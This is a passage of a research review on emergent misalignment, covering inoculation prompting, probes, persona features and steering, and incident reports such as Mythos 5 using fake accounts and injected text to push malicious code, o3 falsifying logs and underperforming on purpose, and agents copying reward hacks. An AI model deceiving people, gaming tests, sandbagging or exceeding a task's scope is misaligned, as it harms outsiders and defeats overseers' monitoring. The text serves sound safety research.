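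Each model's misalignment score is the average of ten numbers. Eight are ratings from the auditing tool Petri, including one for deceiving a user unprompted. The other two are the rates at which the model sabotaged a monitoring system and framed a colleague. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, and runs that never learned to hack did not show this rise. Two inoculating instructions prevented the rise. One told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script, and the other asked it to hack because this would help the developers test their tasks. Models given these instructions still hacked, but they scored about the same as models that never learned to.

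Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same message before RL began, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws. The model seemed to accept this. It approved of its own hacks and defended the idea both in a debate with another model and after being told to distrust what it had recently learned.

After RL, however, the runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The average was higher with the documents on all ten measures, including deception of users. Part of the gap existed before any reward, because the documents alone raised the rate of sabotaging the monitor from about 0 to about 0.9. With the sabotage test excluded from the score, RL raised it from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model with documents and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the model without them, so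 the documents made the effect of reward about four times as large. Hacking alone had only a small effect on Llama by this measure.

Jose and Stastny argue that documents can add an association but cannot easily override one that pretraining has built. As a check, they trained Llama on invented documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. The model became much more consequentialist after it learned to hack, while RL without those documents had little effect on its ethics. They suspect that the documents about harmless hacking may even have strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct, as a public denial can remind people of an accusation. They concede that more or better documents might work, which could explain why Anthropic had more success with this method.

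In the British reproduction, Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation. They trained Olmo 7B under six versions of the instructions, and the models that most often disrupted the monitor and framed the colleague had been trained with inoculating instructions. This is weak evidence against the method, because each version had only one run, and identical runs had differed widely elsewhere in the study. Someone replying in the comments on their post agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make this experiment hard to interpret.

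MacDiarmid and colleagues, by contrast, reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's own RL. Dubiński and colleagues think their own results differed because Anthropic's model learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning, and because reward hacking may be less closely tied to evil in human writing than Hitler is. But a trigger could remain even when misalignment falls on ordinary tests. Jose and Stastny report no tests of their inoculated models under prompts that resemble the training instructions, so a cue might still bring out the misbehaviour.

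### Teaching the model to ignore the cue

Mixing good data with bad narrows the conditions in which a model misbehaves, because it provides the kind of contrast that made Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons respond selectively. The model may also learn to rely on the wrong feature.

Mai and Kaczér (2026) point out in *ContextLift* that in a dataset of bad medical advice, every prompt describes a medical situation and every answer is bad, while the good examples mixed in have neither feature. The model can therefore behave badly whenever somebody mentions their health, whatever they ask. With 20% ordinary good data added, a small Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 5.6% of general questions. When one sentence about a medical situation came before the question, the rate rose to 58.2%.

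Their remedy is closer to discrimination training than plain mixing is. They copied half of the good examples and added a sentence from the bad data to each copy, but kept the good answer. In one copy, a user overwhelmed by security alerts asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen* and gets an ordinary answer. This cut the rate after a cue from 58.2% to 12.8% for medical advice, from 41.9% to 6.1% for legal advice and from 18.9% to 2.6% for security advice. Repeating the good examples without the added sentence had no effect.

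The models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when users asked for advice in the trained field. The added contrast separated this trained habit from the wider misbehaviour that the cue had triggered. Many of the remaining failures were also bad advice on the subject of the cue, given to users who had mentioned it only in passing. The method covers only cues that appear in the training prompts, and Mai and Kaczér tested it on one model.

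In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) pair good examples with neutral instructions, unrelated statements and negated versions of the inoculating instruction, so that training also includes good behaviour under sentences that resemble the trigger. Jenkins and Harrison similarly withheld reward at a neighbouring pitch.

The comparison with pigeons fails in two ways. First, a network may not respond most strongly to the cue that distinguishes the harmful training examples. Mai and Kaczér also trained Qwen on the mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes, in which only fish separated the dangerous recipes from the safe ones. A sentence about the sea raised misalignment from 5.4% to 17.8%, but a sentence about cooking raised it to 25.3%, although four in five of the recipes the model had seen were safe. Second, and more importantly, nothing suggests that a pigeon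 trained to peck at one tone will also do harmful things when it hears that tone, but a network's cue can bring out behaviour that the network never practised.

### What "context-bound" should mean

These experiments distinguish between the context in which a behaviour appears and how broad the behaviour is. The context may be a surface feature, such as a template or a familiar phrase, and the behaviour that appears within it may be much broader than what training rewarded or demonstrated.

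The transfer ratio depends on whether the prompt contains a cue from the training context. Mai and Kaczér's medical model, trained with ordinary good data added, gave bad answers to 98.8% of new medical questions. If its rate on general questions was about zero before training, the ratio for general questions is 5.6/98.8, or about 0.06. With one medical sentence in front of the same questions, it is 58.2/98.8, or about 0.59. An evaluator needs both figures to describe how far the behaviour spread, and needs to vary the cue and the task separately, which is difficult without access to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess every trigger or search for them exhaustively.

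Even if the coding model that lies about its tests were found to deceive only on coding tasks, that finding would not show which part of a coding task triggers the deception. The model might be honest when an evaluator asks about patients' records in plain prose, but give false reports to a hospital whose software sends it the same records as code files.

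## Evidence from inside the networks

Behavioural tests can miss the cue that makes a model lie, but researchers with access to the network can examine the numbers it computes while it writes. The concept-reuse argument for wide transfer requires that the network has learned a general representation of deception from human text and that training strengthens it. There is fairly good evidence that networks have general representations of bad characters, and that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour strengthens them. The evidence is weaker for deception in particular, and weaker still for deception trained by reward.

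### How researchers look inside

As a network processes each fragment of text, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, which has 8,192 entries in Llama 3.3 70B. A concept often corresponds to a direction, a pattern of entries that rise and fall together when the concept is present.

A probe looks for one such direction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to build one for deception:

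1. Give the model the same statement about the world twice, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one.
2. Record the activation at one layer as the model processes the statement. Leave out the last five fragments, so that the probe can't go by whether the statement turns out to be true.
3. Find a weight for each entry so that the weighted sum is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one.
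4. Use the same weights to score new answers.

Suppose an activation had only two entries, averaging (1, 2) for honest answers and (3, 1) for lies. The simplest probe subtracts the first average from the second to get the direction (2, −1). It scores the average honest answer at 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 and the average lie at 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A new answer with the activation (2, 1) scores 3, slightly closer to the average lie. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

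A probe can find only the concept it was trained to find, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Because it can use only a few at a time, many of these directions, which researchers call features, correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so the name is an interpretation.

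Both methods find only correlations between activity and text. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers use activation steering, in which they add a multiple of the direction to the activation, or subtract one, while the model writes and see how its answers change. Steering too strongly makes the answers incoherent, so the studies below that steer with features count only strengths at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.

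### A feature for villains

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's pretraining text, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects or, as Betley and colleagues had done, on insecure code. They compared how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the 1,000 features that looked most promising.

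The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features related to sarcasm. The autoencoder was trained on the version of GPT-4o that had only been through pretraining, so the toxic persona feature was probably in the network before the model was trained to be an assistant.

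Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Broadly malicious behavior and false statements can therefore come from different parts of the same network, and a model could acquire one without the other.

Wang and colleagues also used RL, rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, or for insecure code. They rewarded matched copies for correct answers. Many of the models rewarded for wrong answers became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than an example answer from a misbehaving model, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it. In their written reasoning, some of these models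 named an alternative character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

These runs are weaker evidence about deception. The grader rewarded wrong answers, so the reward did not depend on fooling it. The feature analysis also covered only the GPT-4o models trained on examples. The evidence that reward strengthened a bad character in o3-mini comes from the model's written reasoning.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the case of the coding model. A model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on programming tests in about 80% of attempts. A control copy, trained on the same tasks for the same number of steps but with a stricter grader, almost never cheated. Both copies scored zero on the test for broad misalignment. As training went on, the cheating model became more likely to answer confidently when a question needed tools it did not have, while the control became less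 likely to. The cheating model also more often removed safety checks that blocked its objective. It didn't invent more facts about events after its training data ended, so a general loss of accuracy is an unlikely explanation.

This is some of the best evidence that rewarding hacks can increase dishonesty outside the rewarded task. The researchers also found a "deception" feature in a copy of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. It was most active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model more likely to answer as if it had the missing tools, while adding the toxic persona feature did not. This fits concept reuse better than the idea that cheating makes a model adopt a villainous persona, but the result is preliminary, and the feature came from a model trained on examples rather than by reward.

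Internal changes can also precede visible ones. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. However, *An Emergent Mirage* describes the evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment as limited.

### The same pattern in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models, two from Google's Gemma family, one Llama and one Qwen. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject, to separate the effect of bad advice from that of the subject. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues.

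Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment. Among those that did, the groups that responded to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model drop its restrictions) grew in every model. Some of the manipulation features were about deception. Features for refusing requests, showing empathy and identifying as an assistant shrank.

Vetter and colleagues steered models with 126 selected features, and about one in five made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activated on attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant. Adding it led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning, although the model sometimes described its cruel plans as hypothetical. In Qwen, the strongest feature led to misaligned answers 16% of the time, less than fine-tuning did. Randomly chosen features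 from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general.

Steering could also repair the fine-tuned models. Strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers in the medical Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the features that grew most during fine-tuning were not the ones with the largest effects when steered, and the strongest feature in Gemma 2 and in Qwen did not repair those models across subjects. So a feature can cause misbehaviour without being the main reason a particular model misbehaves.

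### Whether the features came from human text

To find out what kind of writing might have produced these features, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models and picked out those on which 23 of the influential features were most active. Some features were most active on stories about villains, coercion and domination, including pages on fan sites and first-person accounts of abuse. Others were most active on text with a mocking or cynical tone, whatever the subject. Many of the pages were blogs or opinion posts. The web pages were a stand-in for the models' pretraining data, which the companies have not published, and a page that activates a feature need not have helped to create it.

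The researchers then tested whether such pages could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 pages, cleaned them up, wrote a matching user request for each and fine-tuned models on the pairs. The misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and at that rate about a third of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new requests and answers inspired by the same pages, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with slightly under 10% of the answers incoherent. New pairs inspired by random web pages reached only 4.0% with the same model and training settings. The villainous content therefore mattered, but only when written as an assistant's answers, or perhaps only when worded by a language model.

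Experiments at OpenAI support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers and insecure code written by people, misalignment was below 1% in every version that remained coherent.

These results count against the idea that reading about villains is enough to make a model behave like one. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the concepts behind the spread come from human text, because a pretrained model has already read an enormous number of stories about villains and a thousand more add little. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers attach an existing character to the assistant's role. A blog post pasted in place of an answer is poor evidence of how the assistant behaves. Fine-tuning on the raw pages still made the corresponding feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so a feature can become more active without producing the behaviour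 associated with it.

A direct test has to change what a model reads during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing human-written text about AI from the pretraining data made the finished models misaligned less often. Adding invented documents about misaligned AIs, at about 1% of the training text, raised the rate of misalignment on one set of questions from 45% to 51%. Human text therefore has some influence on how a model behaves later. But the experiment changed only text about AI, whereas the concept-reuse argument relies on everything people have written about lying.

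### Why training reaches the general solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more generally. Ordinary training doesn't produce this result, even when the training data contains only bad medical advice. They obtained it by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty presumably discouraged the model from changing its answers on other subjects. Without it, models trained on different harmful datasets all developed much the same internal direction for general misalignment.

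Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one, meaning it gave the training answers a higher probability. It also held up better when they disturbed the network, and it had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. This could explain why training favors the general solution. Training pushes the weights towards whatever reduces the loss most easily, and a small change along a direction that already has a strong influence on the network's predictions can reduce the loss a lot. In the invented coding example, this would mean that strengthening the general tendency to deceive reduces the loss with a smaller change to the weights than strengthening one tied to test files.

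Zhang and colleagues obtained a compatible result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried 29 training schedules for one model and one subject, and none fitted the training data as well while leaving the model better aligned on other subjects.

Both studies used examples of harmful answers, and the general solution they describe is misalignment, which includes more than deception. The preference for a general solution may not hold for reward hacking, which can have explanations other than a bad character. In Yudelson and Ivanov's RL experiments, models readily learned to cheat without becoming misaligned, and they needed no penalty to do so.

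### What reward strengthened in two coding models

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, measured concepts inside models while reinforcement learning was teaching them to cheat. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, programming problems and permission to rewrite the function that ran the tests. The models first rewrote the tests badly, keeping checks that their own solutions failed. They then went back to honest attempts, received little reward, and returned to rewriting, this time with tests that always passed. By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of cases.

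Wu and Tang found a direction for each concept by comparing pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. One "shortcut" sentence described an employee who closes customer complaints without fixing anything because closures count towards the score. One "deception" sentence described a plan to hide one's true intentions. As cheating spread during training, activity along the shortcut direction rose, and it separated cheating answers from the others with an AUROC of 0.97. Activity along the deception direction rose only modestly, and its scores for cheating and honest answers overlapped considerably.

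RL hardly changed the directions. Their cosine similarity before and after training was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. The models seem to have used an existing concept more often instead of building a new one, as the concept-reuse argument assumes. But that concept was closer to gaming a measure than to lying. This fits the reward, which came from a test program, and the finding that rewarded cheating spreads more readily to other scored tasks than to general dishonesty. When Wu and Tang removed the shortcut direction while Phi wrote its answers during training, Phi still ended up cheating 72% of the time, so its cheating did not depend on that direction alone.

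### One representation of lying or several

The deception direction in Wu and Tang's models came from a few dozen sentences about scheming, and it may have been the wrong direction for the dishonesty involved in faking a test. Interpreting such results therefore depends partly on whether a network has one representation of lying or many.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They also asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user with a PhD had named a wrong answer as correct. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement detected these lies hardly better than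 chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

However, a probe trained on all the data detected every kind of falsehood. Ying and colleagues conclude that networks have truth directions at every level of generality, some shared by all kinds of statement and others specific to one. A probe trained on a single kind picks up a mixture of these directions, so its failure on other kinds does not prove that no general direction exists.

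They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lies better in the pretrained versions. Post-training often rewards answers that people like, so reward may have made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other forms of dishonesty. The comparison can't show which part of post-training caused the change.

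*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much better transfer in small models. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But Nyoma warns that the probe might have learned to recognise the instructions, because every lie came from the same role-play instructions while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma then tested probes trained on role-play lies on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. Transfer was well above chance but no longer perfect. Some of the transfer between model families also collapsed when the honest prompts were made as long as the prompts that produced lies.

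Lies a model is instructed to tell may differ from those it tells unprompted. Luikham (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. While the model was answering, its internal directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 expected by chance, so they overlapped substantially but were not the same.

| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | Model | AUROC |
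|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Ordinary true and false statements | Sycophantic lies | Llama 70B, pretrained only | 0.74 |
| Ying and colleagues | Ordinary true and false statements | Sycophantic lies | Llama 70B, after post-training | 0.62 |
| Nyoma | Role-play lies on one subject | Role-play lies on another subject | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 |
| Nyoma | Lies in one format | Lies in the other format | Same model family | 0.87 |
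| Nyoma | Lies in one format | Lies in the other format | Different model family | 0.82 |
| Luikham | Instructed lies | Unprompted lies | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 |
| Luikham | Unprompted lies | Instructed lies | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 |

In the table, probes appear to transfer easily between subjects, less well between formats and worst to lies told to please a user. Natarajan and colleagues similarly found that probes matched to a type of deception beat a single general one, with an average AUROC of 0.80 against 0.72 over ten datasets. That comparison is biased towards the matched probes, because the researchers chose the best one for each dataset after seeing the results.

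Wording can also make a probe look better than it is. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation of honest role-play characters from that of deceptive ones. On three of four models, the resulting direction detected lies across a standard benchmark better than ordinary single-dataset probes. But when a model gave the reply "I do not know the answer." sometimes as a lie and sometimes truthfully, such directions did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen. This matters for the coding model, whose sentence "the function works" is the same whether or not it is true. Training probes on more varied falsehoods helps. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of falsehood, and these probes could distinguish a false denial of a hidden goal from the same denial made truthfully.

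### From a shared representation to a shared habit

If one probe detects several kinds of lie, those lies share some activity inside the network, but that activity may not help produce them. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama on factual questions, most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made the right answer more likely relative to a wrong one, by about 5% on average. The general direction made it about 7% less likely. These effects are small and come from a test of knowledge, but they suggest that the most general direction may be the least useful for controlling what a model says.

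Nyoma's direction also failed to control whether a model lied. Adding it to an honest model removed the correct word from all eight test answers, which at first looked like lying, but the answers were nonsense, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. When he counted only plausible false answers as lies, the count fell to zero. Subtracting the direction from a lying model never made it answer truthfully.

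Luikham had more success with a much larger model. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication raised the fabrication score of answers to ordinary prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, and subtracting the direction for omission lowered the omission score from 50 to 17. The best directions for steering came from the last fragment of the prompt, where a probe could barely tell unprompted lies from honest answers. A direction that detects deception well can therefore control it poorly, and vice versa.

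When researchers steered Gemma 3 by pushing one feature hard, it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, but no fine-tuning run pushed the model that far. Steering shows that a network can produce a behaviour through a certain direction, but not whether reward strengthened that direction in every task or only the link between it and the rewarded cue. Directions that barely move during RL, like those Wu and Tang measured, are consistent with either possibility.

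To test whether rewarded deception spreads through a deception direction inside the model, researchers could reward one copy of a model for misleading a reviewer and compare how active the direction is in that copy and in a control copy on tasks unlike the training. If the rewarded copy also lied more on those tasks, they would remove the direction and see whether the extra lies disappeared. OpenAI's reward-hacking experiment came closest to this test, since it had a matched control and found more dishonesty on tasks unlike the training. But it rewarded the model for cheating a test script, and its deception feature came from a different model.

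## Observations of released systems

Companies give the models they release a great deal of reward training, and some of these models cheat on tasks or overstate what they have done. If reward for cheating led to general dishonesty, the models that cheat most should also lie most where there is nothing to cheat on. This is hard to check in released models, because outsiders have no copy of the same model trained without the faulty rewards. A company's overall rating of a model's behaviour doesn't help much either. Anthropic described the behaviour of Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8, but in a later test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to uninvolved outsiders more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8 did.

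Measuring a single model at successive stages of its training is more useful. In OpenAI's o3, one kind of dishonesty increased over those stages while another decreased.

### Reward-seeking without a villain

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied o3 during RL meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised when nothing in the task's scenario brings it up. In one scenario, the model was told not to use code for its calculations. In its written reasoning, it considered whether a monitor would notice a violation, decided that one would, and chose to obey.

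Such reasoning became more common during RL, in both ability and alignment tests. The share of alignment test runs in which the model's reasoning identified the test as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also began searching its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

By the end of this stretch, the model behaved badly in several scenarios. One tested whether it would falsify a log when it had to record values above a permitted limit and its instructions pushed it hard towards a goal. It misbehaved in 95.2% of runs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of a misaligned persona, such as the "bad boy persona" that appeared in OpenAI's earlier experiments that rewarded wrong answers. They also ran two of the evaluations that Anthropic had used for emergent misalignment, including the questions from Betley and colleagues, and found no misaligned answers or reasoning.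 These results suggest that a model can be dishonest under a strong incentive without being broadly misaligned.

The note is weaker evidence about rewarded cheating, because the model very rarely succeeded in hacking its reward over this part of training and so had little rewarded cheating to generalise from. In another scenario, the model could lie to a safety review board about answers it had given privately. Its rate of misaligned actions there started high and ended at about the same level, so this stretch of RL did not create that dishonesty.

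Between the end of this RL and o3's release, a period that included alignment training, misaligned actions in the log scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But in a scenario where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, they rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The misaligned action there is to do badly on purpose, which misleads the developer about what the model can do. If training had made the model more honest in general, both rates should have fallen.

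Even the fall in the log scenario is hard to interpret, because written metagaming also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model came to act well for good reasons or learned to leave its thoughts about graders out of its reasoning.

### Fake accounts in a security test

In July 2026, Mythos 5, a model already in use, tried to deceive a real person while UK AISI was testing it on a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

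In the worst run, the model submitted a malicious change to an unrelated programmer's GitHub project, then created several fake accounts to press the programmer to approve it. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants into acting on its behalf. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target might use. The programmer did not accept the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

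The fake accounts could help only if the programmer believed they were independent people, so this was much closer to deception than special-casing a test. But the model's reasoning described the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning characters invented by the test's designers. A model that really believed this would be bluffing in a game rather than trying to deceive a real person. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set out to test that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

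### What changed on replay

During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the programmer was a real, uninvolved person on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet, so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack was in scope and would hurt anyone.

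When asked, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person once the researchers had added about four facts about who would be hurt. Even with all 16 facts in place, it still attacked in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked when they said the attack would harm real people. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the programmer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most slight in the others.

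Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern in Mythos 5 "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the programmer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 noted that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. In 12%, it cited the computer's clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. The longer the model worked on the task, the more often it called the programmer simulated.

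They suggest that training rewarded finished tasks and so favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets the work continue, though they stress that their evidence for this is indirect. Such reasoning would still mislead overseers. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's bad reasoning made it look acceptable. But if the hypothesis is right, the reasoning was rewarded because it kept the model working, and fooling the monitor was a side effect, as with the coding model's false message to its user.

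Observations of Mythos 5 also suggest that its alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The Anthropic models that learned to hack and then received safety training on chat showed a similar split. Researchers knew that those models had first been rewarded for cheating, but nobody has shown this for Mythos 5.

### How newer models behaved

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated security challenges in which a model could attack an outsider unconnected to the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it stopped short. The last column matters because a model that believes its environment is fake may behave worse than it would in a real one.

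| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
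| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 aren't equivalent. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack if doing so looked easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

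Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI does not confidently attribute it to training. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models' reasoning did so far more often.

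The trend has continued. Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test influenced the model's choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that they found such influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

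In ordinary use, models seldom write about being tested. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled. If a model's good behaviour on tests depends on suspecting that it is being tested, those tests may be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Cheating picked up from other agents

Released models can also start cheating without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special-casing, so an honest agent had to fail that test or report it. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents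 who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

The label accounts for part of the effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. But the record also showed agents code that passed, which may be why most of them copied even cheats labelled rejected.

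Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. Each agent worked on both problems in one conversation. In another experiment, a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

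Reward can't explain this spread, because every agent ran on fixed weights. The agents cheated on the new problem because the earlier conversation was still in their context, and most of the effect disappeared when a new agent started without it. Afonin and colleagues had similarly produced misbehaviour just by putting bad examples in a prompt. A model could learn a cheat if a company later trained it on the team's accepted work, but Vaid leaves open whether lasting misalignment would follow.

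The new problem was also similar to the old one, since both were programming tasks with a faulty test. Even among such tasks, cheating spread unevenly. In networks of 256 agents, it reached 30% of agents on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another. Vaid counted cheating in the submitted code and didn't measure whether the agents lied about it.

Opus 5.5 allows a rough comparison across the two studies. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, and it never delivered malicious code in AISI's scenarios. This would be expected if honesty on coding tasks and restraint towards outsiders went together, but the evidence comes from a single model that often recognised AISI's scenarios as tests. The ranking of models can also change with the setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus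 4.7 copied its teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Unknown histories and selected stories

Even a strong correlation across released models would not establish the cause, because outsiders don't know what each model was rewarded for. Companies also don't always train models as they intended. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists errors covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version. Conditional misalignment adds to the difficulty, and Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that context-dependent misalignment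 may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

Striking incidents also attract attention out of proportion to how common they are. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim to use sign language, changed his mind after video recordings showed that Nim often copied signs his teachers had just made.

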